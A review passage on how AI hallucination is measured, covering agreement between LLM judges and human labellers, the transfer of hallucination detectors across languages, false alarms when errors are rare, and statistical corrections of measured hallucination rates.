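Judge models agree with people less often when the verdict is harder. In one test by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to decide whether a model had answered or declined, and it matched the human labels on all 200 answers they checked. Agreement fell to 86% when the judge had to grade how plausible an answer was. *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 items.

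Judges are less reliable at classifying errors than at detecting them. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of hallucination in computer code, a judge and human labellers agreed on the outcome for 94% of 138 responses. They agreed on the type of behaviour for only 67% of the 42 responses that both called hallucinations. Tracing a hallucination to its cause often depends on these finer labels. The 94% may overstate agreement, because the researchers re-examined each disputed response after comparing their label with the judge's.

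Some disagreements reflect different standards. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled claims from AI search answers as supported or unsupported. Three judges agreed with one person on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. The two people's samples differed, which may explain part of the gap, but they agreed with each other on only 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one person accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

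Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed summaries whose original labels conflicted with verdicts from a GPT or Gemini model. They judged that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of the conflicts in one dataset and 73% in the other, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. The new accuracy is probably too high, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which the original label and both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained.

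### Transfer to other languages and subjects

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether hallucination detectors work on data they were not trained on. For each of six language models, they trained a small network to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal states, attention patterns and token probabilities. They used three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of it; and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions that also covers subjects such as religion and mathematics. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA after three kinds of training.

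| Model | Trained on Arabic TruthfulQA | Trained on English TruthfulQA | Trained on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

After training in English, Silma's detector did worse than guessing on Arabic questions, while Phi-4-mini's did not get worse. Changing the language hurt detection more than changing the subject for three of the models and less for the other three. A detector may also transfer well in only one direction. Aya's transferred well from English to Arabic, but its AUROC on English questions fell from 0.83 to 0.57 when it was trained in Arabic.

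Alansari and colleagues warn that F1 can hide such failures. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 97.8% on HalluScore but an AUROC of only 0.57. The detector had probably learned to flag every answer, because its F1 was identical in all six training runs and matches the score for flagging all 206 test answers if 197 were false. In that case, only nine test answers were true, so the AUROC is also uncertain, and its rise to 0.72 after training on Arabic TruthfulQA could be due to chance.

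GPT-4o labeled the answers and agreed with one bilingual annotator on 91% of 180 of them (a kappa of 0.82). Its instructions were to treat "I don't know" as correct, whereas Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. Flagging abstentions would therefore lower a detector's score in this study but raise it in theirs.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

Many of these tests use data in which hallucinations are common. Take again a detector that catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 10% of a model's answers are false, nearly half of its flags are right. If only 5% are false, the share of answers it flags is

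$$0.80\times0.05 + 0.10\times0.95 = 0.135$$

Only $0.04/0.135$, or 30%, of the flagged answers are then false. On a test set in which half the answers are false, 89% of the answers flagged by the same detector would be false. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, as long as the score distribution for true answers and the one for false answers each stayed the same.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones. If 1% of all answers were false, only 7% of its flags would be right. If 5% were false, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to about 0.5% of true answers, while still catching 80% of the false ones, for 90% of its flags to be right. A published AUROC doesn't show whether it could do this.

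### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows how often a detector errs can try to correct the hallucination rate. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), the researchers trained a detector to mark hallucinated tokens. They ran it on the answers of 11 open models to 51,133 questions in 30 languages. To measure its precision $P$ and recall $R$, they had GPT-4 write passages and insert errors into them. If the detector marks $H$ of the $N$ tokens in a model's answers, the corrected rate is

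$$\frac{P\cdot H}{R\cdot N}$$

Multiplying by $P$ removes the false alarms, and dividing by $R$ adds the hallucinations that the detector missed.

This is right only if precision stays the same on the new text, and precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Take the detector that catches 80% of false answers, and suppose a tester measured its precision of 30% where 5% of answers were false. If a new model's true rate is 2%, the detector flags

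$$0.80\times0.02 + 0.10\times0.98 = 0.114$$

of its answers. The corrected rate is $0.296/0.80 \times 11.4\%$, or about 4.2%, twice the true rate.

This is because the formula scales the old rate in proportion to the number of flags. On the original text, precision times the flagged share equals recall times the true rate, so $P/R$ is the true rate divided by the flagged share, or 5/13.5. The estimate for the new model is therefore $11.4\% \times 5/13.5$. But flags don't fall in proportion to hallucinations, because almost all the false alarms remain. When hallucinations are more common than in the original text, the estimate is too low, so a true rate of 20% would come out as 8.9%.

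To measure precision, ul Islam and colleagues used about 1,500 short passages in five languages, in which people had marked 5,777 hallucinated spans, nearly four per passage. If ordinary answers contain fewer hallucinations, the published averages of 7% to 12% of tokens hallucinated are probably too high.

The correction also affects comparisons between languages. Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, 16.8%. The detector had 83% precision but only 33% recall in Hebrew, so the formula multiplied the share of marked tokens by about 2.5. For Sindhi, which had the lowest estimated rate, 5.8%, the factor was about 1.2. Before correction, the two rates were roughly 6.7% and 4.9%.

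To check the estimated rates, the researchers recalculated them for three models in five languages, using precision and recall based on human labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83. This correlation is weaker support than it seems because both sets start from the same marked tokens and rely on the same inserted errors.

An older formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, doesn't carry over the old rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in terms of sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of true answers that the detector leaves unflagged. If $f$ is the share of answers flagged,

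$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the new model, this gives $(0.114+0.90-1)/(0.80+0.90-1) = 0.02$, the correct 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the same correction works for judges. Without the correction, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers would give 30% accuracy to a model that got everything wrong.

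When hallucinations are rare, small errors in the measured specificity can change this estimate substantially. If the tester had measured a specificity of 88% instead of 90%, the estimated rate would be −0.9%, and at 92% it would be 4.7%. Errors of two percentage points are normal when specificity is measured on 200 true answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting every model's score with the same judge error rates can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false answers from two models but wrongly flags 10% of Model A's true answers and 5% of Model B's. If the true hallucination rates are 5% for A and 8% for B, the judge flags 13.5% of A's answers and 11% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 5% for A and 1.4% for B, so B appears better even though it hallucinates more. To avoid this, the tester needs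 human labels for some of each model's answers.

### Existing and missing checks

The table lists the main evidence behind each measure and method of attribution, along with an important check that is still missing.

| Measure or method | Existing check | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Counted wrong answers | Reference answers | A correction for the grader's own mistakes |
| Claim-by-claim scores | Wikipedia or web searches | The truth of claims that the source omits |
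| Questions about invented subjects | A search of a large public text collection | A search of the tested models' own training data |
| Test loss | Held-out human text | A count of falsehoods from models that differ only in loss |
| Reverse cross-entropy | Artificial languages with known rules; human ratings of fluency | Human labels for truth |
| Hallucination scale (Shibata) | Letter ciphers with known dictionaries | Any count of false statements |
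| Calibrated Entropy Score (Villani and colleagues) | Labelled answers from ten models on eight question sets | Reference entropies from separate answers or another task |
| Semantic entropy and mutual information | Labelled answers to test questions | False alarms at the error rates of ordinary use |
| Residual entropy | True and false statements; human preferences | Questions with a known number of right answers |
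| Spilled energy | Nine benchmarks | Models with shifted logits but identical output |
| ECLIPSE | 200 answers, half of them with inserted errors | Errors that a model made unprompted |
| Neurons linked to hallucination | Labelled answers, with mixed transfer to other subjects | Wrong answers that become right when the neurons change |
| Rare facts | Training data with controlled repetition | A fixed number of facts, with only their repetition varied |
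| Limited memory | Random strings and book numbers | Ordinary answers from models that differ only in available memory |
| Strong associations | Invented people whose surnames predict their details | Evidence that existing models knew the right answers |
| Knowledge overshadowing | Controlled frequencies; predictions for fine-tuned models | Retraining on ordinary text with the balance of facts changed |
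| Tracing errors to words in the prompt | Repeated errors in altered prompts; OLMo's training text | Retraining without the association |
| Relational linearity (Lu and colleagues) | Correlations across 15 relations | A change to the model's representation of a relation |
| Separate probes of a decisive fact | Answers with full profiles in the prompt | Probes of every other detail in the question |
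| Rewording test (Kim and colleagues) | Stable labels after about ten rewordings | Models trained on a known set of facts |
| Six-answer test of knowledge | Different responses to correction | Models trained on a known set of facts |
| Prompt sensitivity | Five models and five prompt styles | Equivalent prompts, with a comparison of answers to each question |
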